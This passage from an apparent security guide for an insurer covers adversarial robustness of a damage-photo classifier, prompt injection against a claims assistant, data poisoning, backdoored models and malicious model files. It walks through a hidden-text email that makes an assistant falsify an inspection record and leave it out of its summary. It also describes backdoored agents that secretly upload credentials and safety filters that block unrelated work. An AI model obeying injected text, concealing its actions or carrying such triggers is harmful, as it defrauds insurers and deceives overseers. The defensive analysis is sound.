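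minimise over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y, θ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

This is more durable than hiding the gradient because the model itself changes. But it makes the model less accurate on ordinary photos, and papers on robust models rarely report by how much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with normally trained models of the same or a similar design. The average loss of accuracy on ordinary photos ranged from 3.5 percentage points on the easiest benchmark to 17.5 on the hardest. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points.

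On ImageNet, a large set of photos in a thousand classes, Bunzel had an exact match for all 30 models, and the average loss was 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. If the insurer lost as much on 100,000 photos a year, it would misjudge 8,500 more of them, flagging some honest customers and passing some fakes. The loss may be smaller when sorting photos into two classes instead of a thousand. The insurer would have to train both versions on its own claims to find out.

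Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. An attack of ten steps adds ten gradient calculations to each one that ordinary training needs. The highest-ranked CIFAR-10 model used 300 million additional synthetic images, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet from a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. Few insurers have nearly that many photos of damage to train on.

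### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training comes with no guarantee, since its robust accuracy is measured only against the attacks used in testing. Randomised smoothing does provide a guarantee. The system adds different random noise to many copies of a photo, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Suppose the most common answer has probability pA under this noise and the runner-up has probability pB. No change to the photo shorter than the certified radius

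R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can then alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The guarantee works because a small change to the photo moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. In this example, a change of length 0.3 can lower the leading answer's share from 90% to 75% at worst. A change of length 0.64 can lower it to 50% at worst, where the runner-up could tie. Cohen and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), proved that this radius is tight, meaning that σ and the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger one.

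R limits the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, whereas ε limits the change to each pixel. The attack on the linear classifier changed 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each, so the whole change has length √10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0. The guarantee would not cover it, because the certified radius is 0.64. With two classes and σ still at 0.5, the leading answer would need a share of about 98% for the guarantee to cover this change.

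More noise can extend the radius, but it also hides details that the classifier needs. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports that raising σ from 0.12 to 3.00 on CIFAR-10 increased the average radius for correctly classified images from 0.34 to 1.80, but the classifier got more images wrong. The system also estimates pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. The guarantee covers the stability of the answer and not its correctness, so smoothing can certify a wrong answer.

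Formal verification proves mathematically, without sampling, that no input change within a set limit alters the model's answer. Vassilev and colleagues consider it promising but note that it requires a lot of computation, scales poorly and supports only some of the operations that networks use.

### Minimum controls for the photo classifier

Adversarial training and smoothing protect against changes up to a chosen size ε, but a fraudster has no reason to stay within that limit. An entirely generated photo of a dent may be enough to get a claim approved, whether by a person or an automated system. A baseline should therefore require controls that still work when the classifier is wrong.

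Input checks are the cheapest defence. The insurer can accept only expected file types, convert every photo to a standard size and compression, and compare it with photos from earlier claims. These steps catch reused photos and disrupt some carelessly made alterations. A detector for AI-generated images can add a warning, but the insurer should not decide a claim on that result alone, because attackers can evade the detector and it can flag honest people's photos. Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at the loss adjusters Woodgate & Clark, has raised the second concern (O'Hanlon, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, 2026).

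The insurer also needs a second source of evidence, which Luciano and colleagues recommend along with expert judgement. This could be a garage inspection, data from the car or a repair invoice, though an invoice from a garage that is party to the fraud adds nothing. If an altered photo passes the classifier half the time and an independent inspection misses one false claim in ten, only 5% of such claims pass both. A second image classifier would add much less, because an attack that works on one model often works on another.

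A person should review any decision where a mistake would be costly. Some systems, including a commercial phishing detector described by Vassilev and colleagues, send people only the model's low-confidence cases. This helps with ordinary errors, but the network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked was wrong with 97.6% confidence, so the most successful alterations may never reach a reviewer. The insurer should select claims for review by their value and add a random sample of the rest. Reviewers need the other evidence as well as the photo, since people cannot reliably tell good AI-generated images from real ones.

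Most of the remaining risk is in the claims that nobody reviews. If the insurer automatically pays claims under £1,000, a fraudster who finds an alteration that works can reuse it on a series of £900 claims until a random check catches one. A cap on automatic payments to each claimant and through each garage limits the loss, though a fraudster with several identities can still exceed the cap.

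## Prompt injection in language models and agents

A claimant can attack the insurer's assistant with an ordinary English sentence in an email, whereas fooling the photo classifier takes some calculation. Because the assistant can call tools, the attack can change the insurer's records as well as produce a wrong answer.

### From an email to a tool call

Suppose the insurer has connected the assistant to its claims mailbox, the policy look-up and a tool for updating claim records. An injection could then work as follows.

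1. A claimant emails about a dented door. One passage, perhaps in white text on a white background, asks whoever processes the email to record that a garage has inspected the car. No garage has.
2. A claims handler asks the assistant to summarise the morning's emails.
3. The assistant fetches the email, and its software adds the text to the model's context (all the text in front of it), which already holds the insurer's standing instructions and the handler's request.
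4. The model treats the claimant's passage as one more instruction and produces a tool call that sets the inspection field to "done".
5. The software runs the call under the assistant's own login.
6. The model writes a normal summary that leaves out the inspection.

Input validation would not block the tool call, which contains a real claim number and a value the field accepts. A parameterised query would not help either, because the assistant issues the command itself and nothing in the command shows that a claimant prompted it.

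Security engineers call this kind of fault a confused deputy, in which a program with high privileges acts for someone with lower ones. David C argues that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable". In the worst case, an injection lets the attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. The insurer should therefore ask whether it would give every claimant a login to its claim records.

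A jailbreak differs from an injection in that the attacker is the user and the target is the model's own rules. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) describes two common techniques: wrapping a forbidden request in a fictional story, and leading up to it gradually over a conversation. If a garage employee does this, the insurer can suspend their account, whereas after an injection the account that made the request belongs to a claims handler who did nothing wrong. Jailbreaks should also do the insurer less damage, provided that each user's session carries only that user's permissions. The garage employee might then get the assistant to write phishing emails but could not access another garage's claims.

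### A public competition

The security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition to test how often prompt injections work. Its partners were the UK's AI Security Institute and several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, whose models were among the targets. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 of those attempts, or about 3.2%, succeeded.

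Each participant controlled one piece of material that an agent would read, such as an email, a code file or part of a web page, and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In one scenario, the participant had to get an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to conceal the injection and the harmful action. A program checked what the agent had done, and a language model scored the reply.

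The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A buyer who saw only the per-attempt rate might therefore overestimate a model's safety.

The concealment requirement also lowers the rates. Participants got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but the reply met the conditions in only about half of those successful attempts. For the insurer, a false inspection record matters even when the summary mentions it, although the handler then has a chance to correct it.

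In other respects the competition favoured the attackers. They could read the whole conversation before writing the injection, and they knew which tool call they had to cause. A claimant would have to guess both, though a former claims handler might not have to. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. They did not test multi-turn attacks.

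Attackers could also reuse successful attacks on other models. Dziemian and colleagues re-ran a sample of successful attacks on every model and found that the 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. One template, with small wording changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Someone who wants to attack the insurer can therefore test attacks on a publicly available model, preferably a robust one, and send the insurer only those that worked.

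Buying a more capable model does not reliably protect against prompt injection. Across the 13 models, scores on a test of scientific reasoning correlated only weakly with resistance to injection, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think the model's family and training matter more.

### Attackers that adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded in more than 90% of cases for most of the twelve. A case counted as a success if a search eventually found a working attack, which may have taken many attempts.

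In one method, Nasr and colleagues had a language model write variants of an attack, tested them on the defended system, and used the most successful as the starting point for the next round. This method succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, compared with 2% for a fixed set of attacks. The researchers also recruited more than 500 people to attack the defences. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded every time.

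These attackers had advantages that a claimant would lack. Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit computation, and when they attacked filters, they let the search see each filter's confidence score, which the insurer can keep private. But withholding information helped only a little with MELON, a defence that relies partly on a prompt the attacker does not know. The search beat it in 76% of cases without knowing how it worked and in 95% with full knowledge.

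By autumn 2026 the newest models seemed to resist almost all human-written attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a November report from Google DeepMind (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026), describes human attacks in the Gray Swan competition as close to saturation, with fewer than 1% succeeding against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. However, that figure comes from Google's own safety report and from replays of recorded attacks. People attacking the newer models directly could have adapted their wording.

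Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger automated attacker, a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes, could see the best attacks so far, and had up to 320 tries between them at each of 100 scenarios. Each scenario had a goal unrelated to the user's task, such as logging someone's blood pressure while the target agent was booking a chemistry lesson. An attack succeeded only if the target agent made the tool call for that goal with almost exactly the right details.

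The table gives the results for the strongest attacker, a swarm running on Gemini 4 Argon, as shares of scenarios in which it succeeded.

| Model under attack | Within 150 tries | Within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

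The last three models have open weights. An insurer that runs one of them on its own servers keeps claimants' data in-house, but it should assume that a determined attacker can redirect the model almost at will.

The results may exaggerate the danger because the goals were mostly harmless. A model that will log a stranger's blood pressure might still refuse to falsify an inspection. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test whether a model ignores stray instructions, separately from whether it knows what is dangerous. They also point out that an attacker can combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful act. For example, marking a car as inspected looks harmless, even when the record is false.

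They also switched off the defences that Google runs outside its models, so the Gemini figures describe the models alone. In one small test, they left those defences on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with a swarm running on GLM-5.3. The swarm succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios (7.5%) within 25 tries. The table shows 99%, but in this test the attacker was weaker, it had fewer tries and the scenarios came from another benchmark, so the difference does not show how much the outside defences contributed.

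Every model in the study performed worse against a better attacker. When the swarm ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, it had almost no success against Gemini 4 Argon in 150 attempts. A supplier's test result can therefore go out of date even if its model doesn't change, because attackers also gain access to better models.

New model versions do not always resist prompt injection better than earlier ones. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and Anthropic reported this inconspicuously under a reassuring headline. Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark.

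A buyer also needs to know which model is answering. Fable has the same weights as Mythos but passes some requests on sensitive topics to a less capable model. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's evaluations of Fable 5.1 ran on this fallback model. The insurer should therefore test both Fable and the fallback model.

### Three kinds of defence and what they cost

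Suppliers can train a model to put the operator's and user's instructions above anything it reads in a document. This evidently helps, since models of similar capability differ widely in how often they follow injected instructions. Nasr and colleagues think MetaSecAlign failed, like early defences for image classifiers, because its developers trained it on a fixed set of attacks and new attacks were different. They expect better results from training that continually searches for new attacks, as adversarial training does for images.

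Training a model to resist injected instructions can also make it ignore legitimate ones. A garage may write to an insurer asking that all replies quote a new reference number, and the insurer's handler may want the assistant to comply. A model that ignores every instruction in an email is safer but less useful for dealing with emails. When the insurer tests resistance to attack, it should also test whether the assistant still handles legitimate instructions in ordinary correspondence.

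Filters examine a model's inputs or outputs and block anything suspicious. They are easy to add because they don't require changing the model. Nasr and colleagues bypassed three of the four filters they tested in more than 90% of cases and the fourth in 71%. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate messages.

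Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a filter catches 90% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate emails. For every 10,000 emails, the insurer's staff would have to check about 100 false alarms to find, at best, one attack, and they would probably soon stop checking carefully.

Filters that block misuse by the user, which are related to injection filters, can also interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity safeguards interrupted unrelated tasks. The two models have identical weights, so the comparison isolates the effect of filtering unusually well, though injection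 filters may have a larger or smaller effect.

The remaining approach is to design the system so that untrusted text cannot trigger a privileged action even if the model obeys it. David C cites a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An insurer's assistant reading a claimant's email could then do only what the claimant is allowed to do.

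One way to build this is to have a model with no tools read the email and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the claim number, the date of the accident and one of eight types of request. Ordinary code checks the form and passes it to the part of the system that can act, which never receives the email. No field on the form can hold the claimant's hidden passage. If the form had a free-text box and a second model read it, though, the injection could still get through.

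A design like this gives up some of the flexibility that makes language models attractive. The assistant can't handle a request its designers left off the form, and somebody has to approve the actions it may no longer take alone. If handlers approved 180 changes a day at 20 seconds each, this would take an hour. The insurer might accept that for claim records but not for routine acknowledgements, where a mistake does little harm.

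None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke separates privileges in this way, so their results don't show how well such designs resist attacks. The case for these designs is that a missing permission limits the damage even if the model obeys an attacker, whereas training and filtering only reduce the chance that it obeys. A baseline should therefore require limits on permissions and treat training and filters as additions.

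### What Vassilev's theorem implies

If it applied fully, Vassilev's proof that no finite set of guardrails stops every adversarial prompt would permanently rule out a perfect filter. The proof adapts mathematician Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's theorem.

The set of prompts that a company's policy forbids is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words. The statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits" is true of infinitely many of these prompts, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt.

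Suppose a checker, meaning any system of guardrails that verifies statements by examining proofs, could confirm for even one prompt that no program shorter than n bits can output it. Someone could then write a program that tries every prompt and every proof until the checker confirms a case, and then outputs that prompt. The program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. But it outputs a prompt that the checker confirmed no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so for large n the checker can never confirm the statement, although it is true of infinitely many prompts.

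Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow from the proof alone. The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about how far a prompt can be compressed, which a filter doesn't need to know to block the prompt. A filter that rejects every prompt is finite and stops all the adversarial ones. An assistant that accepts only ten fixed questions could be equally secure. The conclusion is plausible for systems that have to accept free text, but the long record of defences that attackers have broken is better evidence for it than the proof.

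Real models limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite and a complete list of bad ones could exist in principle. Vassilev extends the theorem to this case. He also argues that, in practice, testing every prompt within the limit would take more resources than exist on Earth.

The insurer's baseline should still not require a supplier to stop all injections, and the insurer should not believe a supplier that says it can. It should ask how often attacks succeeded, how hard the testers tried and how quickly the supplier responds to new attacks. The theorem gives no reason to doubt that limiting an assistant's tools works, since an assistant with no way to make a payment cannot make one, whatever the prompt.

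Defenders can make the search for a working prompt more expensive, as NIST pointed out, but rough figures suggest the insurer cannot rely on this. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens. If each try sent 5,000 tokens to a model at that price, 320 tries would cost $16, plus the cost of the model's replies and of running the attacking agents. A fraudster could spend many times that amount and still profit from a single false claim for £900, then use the same wording again. The insurer therefore also has to reduce how much a fraudster can gain from a successful attack.

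### Minimum controls for the assistant

The insurer can start by listing the assistant's tools and asking what a dishonest claimant would do with each. Ordinary code outside the model should then enforce limits on how the assistant uses those tools.

| Tool | What a claimant could do with direct access | Limit while the assistant is handling a claimant's email |
|---|---|---|
| Policy look-up | Read other customers' policies | Only the policy for the claim that the handler has open |
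| Claim records | Mark a car as inspected | The assistant proposes a change and a handler approves it |
| Outgoing email | Write to anyone in the insurer's name | Drafts only |
| Payments | Pay a false claim | No access |

The limits on the assistant's permissions have to last as long as the claimant's text stays in the context. If the assistant reads an email and regains its full permissions for the handler's next question, it could still act on an instruction hidden in that email.

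Handlers should approve the tool call itself, not the model's description of it. The competition's successful attacks produced harmful actions along with innocent-looking replies, so an approval screen that showed the model's explanation could mislead the handler in the same way. Ordinary software can build the screen from the call instead, showing the claim number, the old value and the new value.

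Filters and clear markings around outside text are worth having because they require few resources and stop careless attacks. The insurer should also hide the model's reasoning from outsiders. Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as both attacker and target, and the attacker succeeded within 150 tries in 39% of scenarios when it could see the target's reasoning, compared with 27% when it could not.

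The insurer should log every tool call along with the text the model had read. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an injection, so a run of failed or refused calls may be an early warning. The log also lets staff find and reverse changes after an attack. Staff need a way to switch off a single tool without shutting down the whole assistant. Each time the supplier changes the model or its fallback, the insurer should repeat its injection tests with attacks adapted to its own tools and defences.

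Handlers will still approve some bad changes, particularly at the end of a long day. An injection can also do harm without calling any tool. If a claimant's email causes the assistant to leave a doubtful detail out of a summary, no permission blocks the omission, the log of tool calls looks normal, and the handler approves the claim based on the summary. Requiring handlers to read the original emails for large claims, and for a random sample of small ones, would catch some of these cases but would take back some of the time the assistant was meant to save.

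## Poisoned training data and tampered models

Evasion and prompt injection begin once a model is in use. An attacker can also act months earlier, by planting malicious examples in training data (data poisoning) or malicious code in a model file that others will download. A baseline that starts at deployment is too late to prevent these attacks, because the insurer would be protecting a model that already behaves as the attacker intended. Repair is also slow, because if the malicious examples entered during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch.

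### How bad material gets in

Developers take most pretraining text from the public web, where people can add text to pages they do not own. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment under a web page would end up in training data. The researchers inserted comments into saved copies of pages, rather than posting on live sites, and ran the copies through an openly published data pipeline. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 72% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still held one passed the filters. Multiplied together, these figures give a 0.13% chance that any given page would carry an inserted comment into the training data.

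To get 250 poisoned documents into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, about 6,500 of which would accept a comment. Software can post on that scale, although sites' defences against bots would raise the number of pages needed. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report in *AI Integrity* that a similar route worked in 2025. They say that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that the text let users get round the model's safety rules.

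Shared and bought datasets carry their own risks. Some consist only of web addresses, so an attacker who buys a lapsed address controls what later users download from it. If the insurer bought labelled photos of damaged cars, it would depend on the honesty of labellers it had never met.

Users can also supply training data directly, because some developers retrain models on users' ratings of answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated users who could only write prompts and rate the replies, and who rewarded false financial news. With 100 of these malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, a model chose the false answer to 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without them. The ratings had much less effect on answers to open-ended questions about the same false news, where the model usually went back to what it had learned in pretraining.

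The remaining route is a model file that is already malicious when the organisation downloads it.

### A fake OpenAI model

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). An insurer might well want to use it on claimants' emails. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found a malicious imitation on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the imitation's description was almost identical to OpenAI's, except that it told users to run a script from the repository.

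The script first printed fake training output. It then fetched commands from an outside website, using a function whose name suggested that it checked the files for changes. On Windows machines, these commands installed a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The attacker could change the commands without touching the repository.

The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these figures were almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two machine-like patterns. Before Hugging Face removed the repository, a buyer who took popularity as a sign of safety would have chosen it.

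### Poor performance and hidden triggers

Some poisoning makes a model less accurate overall. For example, an attacker might relabel photos of faked dents as honest, a technique that the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) calls label flipping. An ordinary accuracy test usually reveals the damage if the attacker could not also reach the test data. If the insurer took its training and test photos from the same falsely labelled batch, the poisoned classifier would seem accurate.

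A backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. Suppose the insurer's classifier passes any photo that shows a certain yellow sticker on the windscreen. A test set of 10,000 photos probably contains no such sticker, so the classifier scores as well as a clean one. Even if five faked photos did show it, accuracy would fall by only 0.05 percentage points. Testers also cannot try every possible trigger. For a text model, a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences.

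In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents that upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. Across 18 standard benchmarks, the average scores of their larger poisoned models were within 0.6 percentage points of the original model's. In the main test, the agents uploaded the credentials on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger and never mentioned it in their replies.

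### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data. That would protect large models, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is a great deal of text. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

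The team trained each model size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and trained every version three times. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

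The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet they worked about equally well on both. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to a backdoor's success.

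A likely reason is that clean examples do not contain the trigger, so they do not teach the model to ignore it. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned examples in their training data.

However, the figure of 250 applies to a simple backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, which is of little use to a thief. The largest models tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survived the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

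In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned pretraining data, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agents download and run an attacker's program. Each agent got 32 tries at every test prompt, and the attack counted as successful on a prompt if at least one try produced the malicious command.

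When the poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts against the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. The trigger in that test was an ordinary-looking folder name that could occur in a user's own request. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the attack succeeded on 10.5% of prompts. With the rare string and 2,500 documents, it succeeded on 1.4%, in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents were ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, but they produced only a weak backdoor when the behaviour was more complicated.

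Pallakonda and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but the threshold was higher. In 161 fine-tuning runs, no backdoor worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

Evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. Hu and colleagues' attack worked better on larger models, succeeding on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another, with no trigger, and found that clean fine-tuning removed more of it from larger models. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, the poison raised the preference by 19 percentage points before fine-tuning and by 2.6 afterwards. The two studies planted such different behaviours that neither result predicts what would happen in a model hundreds of times larger. A baseline should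 still not treat poison as harmless just because it is a tiny percentage of the data.

### What a small group could feed the insurer

Suppose the insurer retrains its photo classifier every year on 100,000 photos. Whenever a claimant successfully appeals against a fraud flag, the insurer adds the photo to the training data with the label "honest". If twenty people working together each appeal five times a year and handlers uphold half of these appeals, the group supplies 50 false examples, or 0.05% of the data.

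The group's share of the corrections is much larger. If honest claimants win 400 appeals in the same year, the group has supplied 50 of the 450 corrected photos, or 11%. An insurer that gave corrections extra weight, or updated the classifier on them alone, would increase the group's influence. If the group also puts the yellow sticker in every photo and nobody else uses it, the classifier learns how to treat the sticker only from the group's photos.

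The insurer can test whether 50 photos would plant a backdoor in this classifier, which experiments on language models cannot show. It would add 50 mislabelled fake photos with a harmless mark to a copy of its data, train a test version on that copy, and check whether other fakes with the same mark pass.

The insurer can also make the group's task harder by requiring an independent inspection to support each appeal before the photo enters the training data. If inspections again miss one false claim in ten, only 10 of the group's 100 appeals get through. If the insurer also considers only one corrected photo per claimant each year, the group has 20 chances and gets about two photos through. Someone with several identities can exceed that limit, so the insurer should also cap contributions by garage and by bank account. The caps will exclude some genuine corrections, particularly from busy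 honest garages, so the classifier may keep making those mistakes for longer.

### Controls on training data

Provenance records show where each item came from, when it arrived, who labelled it and which versions of the model used it. They do not prevent poisoning, but once the insurer uncovers a fraud ring, staff can use them to find and remove every photo the ring supplied and retire the affected versions. The insurer cannot compile such a record for its supplier's pretraining data, so it has to ask for the documentation that ETSI requires of developers.

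Filtering makes poisoning harder. If a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to survive must get 25,000 into the unfiltered data. Current filters are not that selective because they are designed to detect poor writing, not malice. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments passed, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments, a difference that was not significant. Some developers also have a model rewrite text before training. Rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived. Graf and colleagues suggest removing user comments or filtering them separately from the rest of the page.

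### Controls on model files

Changing a single weight changes a model file's cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, so the insurer can detect tampering by comparing its copy's hash with the one the supplier published. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since the supplier calculated the hash, but the file may already have been compromised by then. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built would pass this check, because in their scenario the publisher plants the backdoor before release. The insurer should also get the hash through a separate channel from the file, since anyone who can replace a file on a download page may be able to replace the hash beside it.

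Some file formats can carry code. Pickle, a common format for Python programs, can run commands as soon as someone loads the file. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed language model that contained no real weights, only a 10-kilobyte pickle file that gave an attacker remote control of the computer. Users downloaded it 108 times in three days, while Hugging Face's scanners either reported no issue or had not finished. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes another case, in which Hugging Face had flagged the files as unsafe but still let people download them.

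The safetensors format stores a model's weights without executable code, so a baseline can require it and ban pickle files. These rules would not have stopped the fake Privacy Filter, whose malware was in a separate script. Staff should also refuse unreviewed scripts and first open any new model on an isolated machine with no stored passwords or internet access.

### Scanning for backdoors

Neither a matching hash nor a safe format shows how the weights will behave. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of several years of work by the US intelligence research agency IARPA on finding backdoors in finished models. One method looks for statistical anomalies in the weights. It is fast, but works best on small models and when testers have reference models for comparison. The other works backwards to reconstruct the trigger, which takes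 far more computation but was arguably more successful. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and large language models remained an unsolved problem. The teams also found no way to be certain that a backdoor had been removed.

Newer scanners are more promising but still limited. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced one that works only on models with published weights. It extracts text the model has memorised and ranks suspicious fragments as possible triggers, so testers need not know the trigger in advance (The Hacker News, 2026). However, it depends on the trigger appearing in the extracted text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 sampled texts was related to it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune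 Weights* (2026) reports a method that identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the model, but both models it used were very small by current standards.

A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, and the insurer needs controls that work even if its model has one. The assistant needs the same tool limits that help contain prompt injection, plus a check on each tool call. In testing, the monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues recommend caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. At 1,000 legitimate calls a day, it would raise about 17 false alarms. But all the malicious calls in the test carried the same command, so the result does not show how well the monitor would catch others.

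The photo classifier makes no tool calls that the insurer could check, so if it has a backdoor, the insurer's best chance of noticing is the random review of small claims. If staff review one claim in 50 and always recognise a fake, a group that submits 50 false claims of £900 has a 36% chance of collecting all £45,000 without any of them being reviewed.

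## Drift after deployment

The random reviews that might expose a backdoor can also reveal drift, which is a more ordinary problem. A classifier that was sound at release goes out of date as claims and fraudsters change, and a language model can behave differently after its supplier changes it. ETSI recommends monitoring for such changes but doesn't require it, so an insurer that wants monitoring has to write it into its own baseline.

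### Data drift and concept drift

Let x be an input, such as a photo, and y the correct answer for it, "honest" or "fraudulent". The probability of a particular photo arriving with a particular correct answer is

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x).

Data drift is a change in p(x), which is how often each kind of photo arrives. Concept drift is a change in p(y|x), which is how likely each answer is for a given kind of photo.

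A storm season causes data drift at the insurer. Photos of hail-dented roofs, many of them taken in poor light, might rise from 5% of claims to 30%. A dented roof is as likely to be genuine as before, so p(y|x) hasn't changed. The classifier may still make more mistakes, because its training data contained few such photos.

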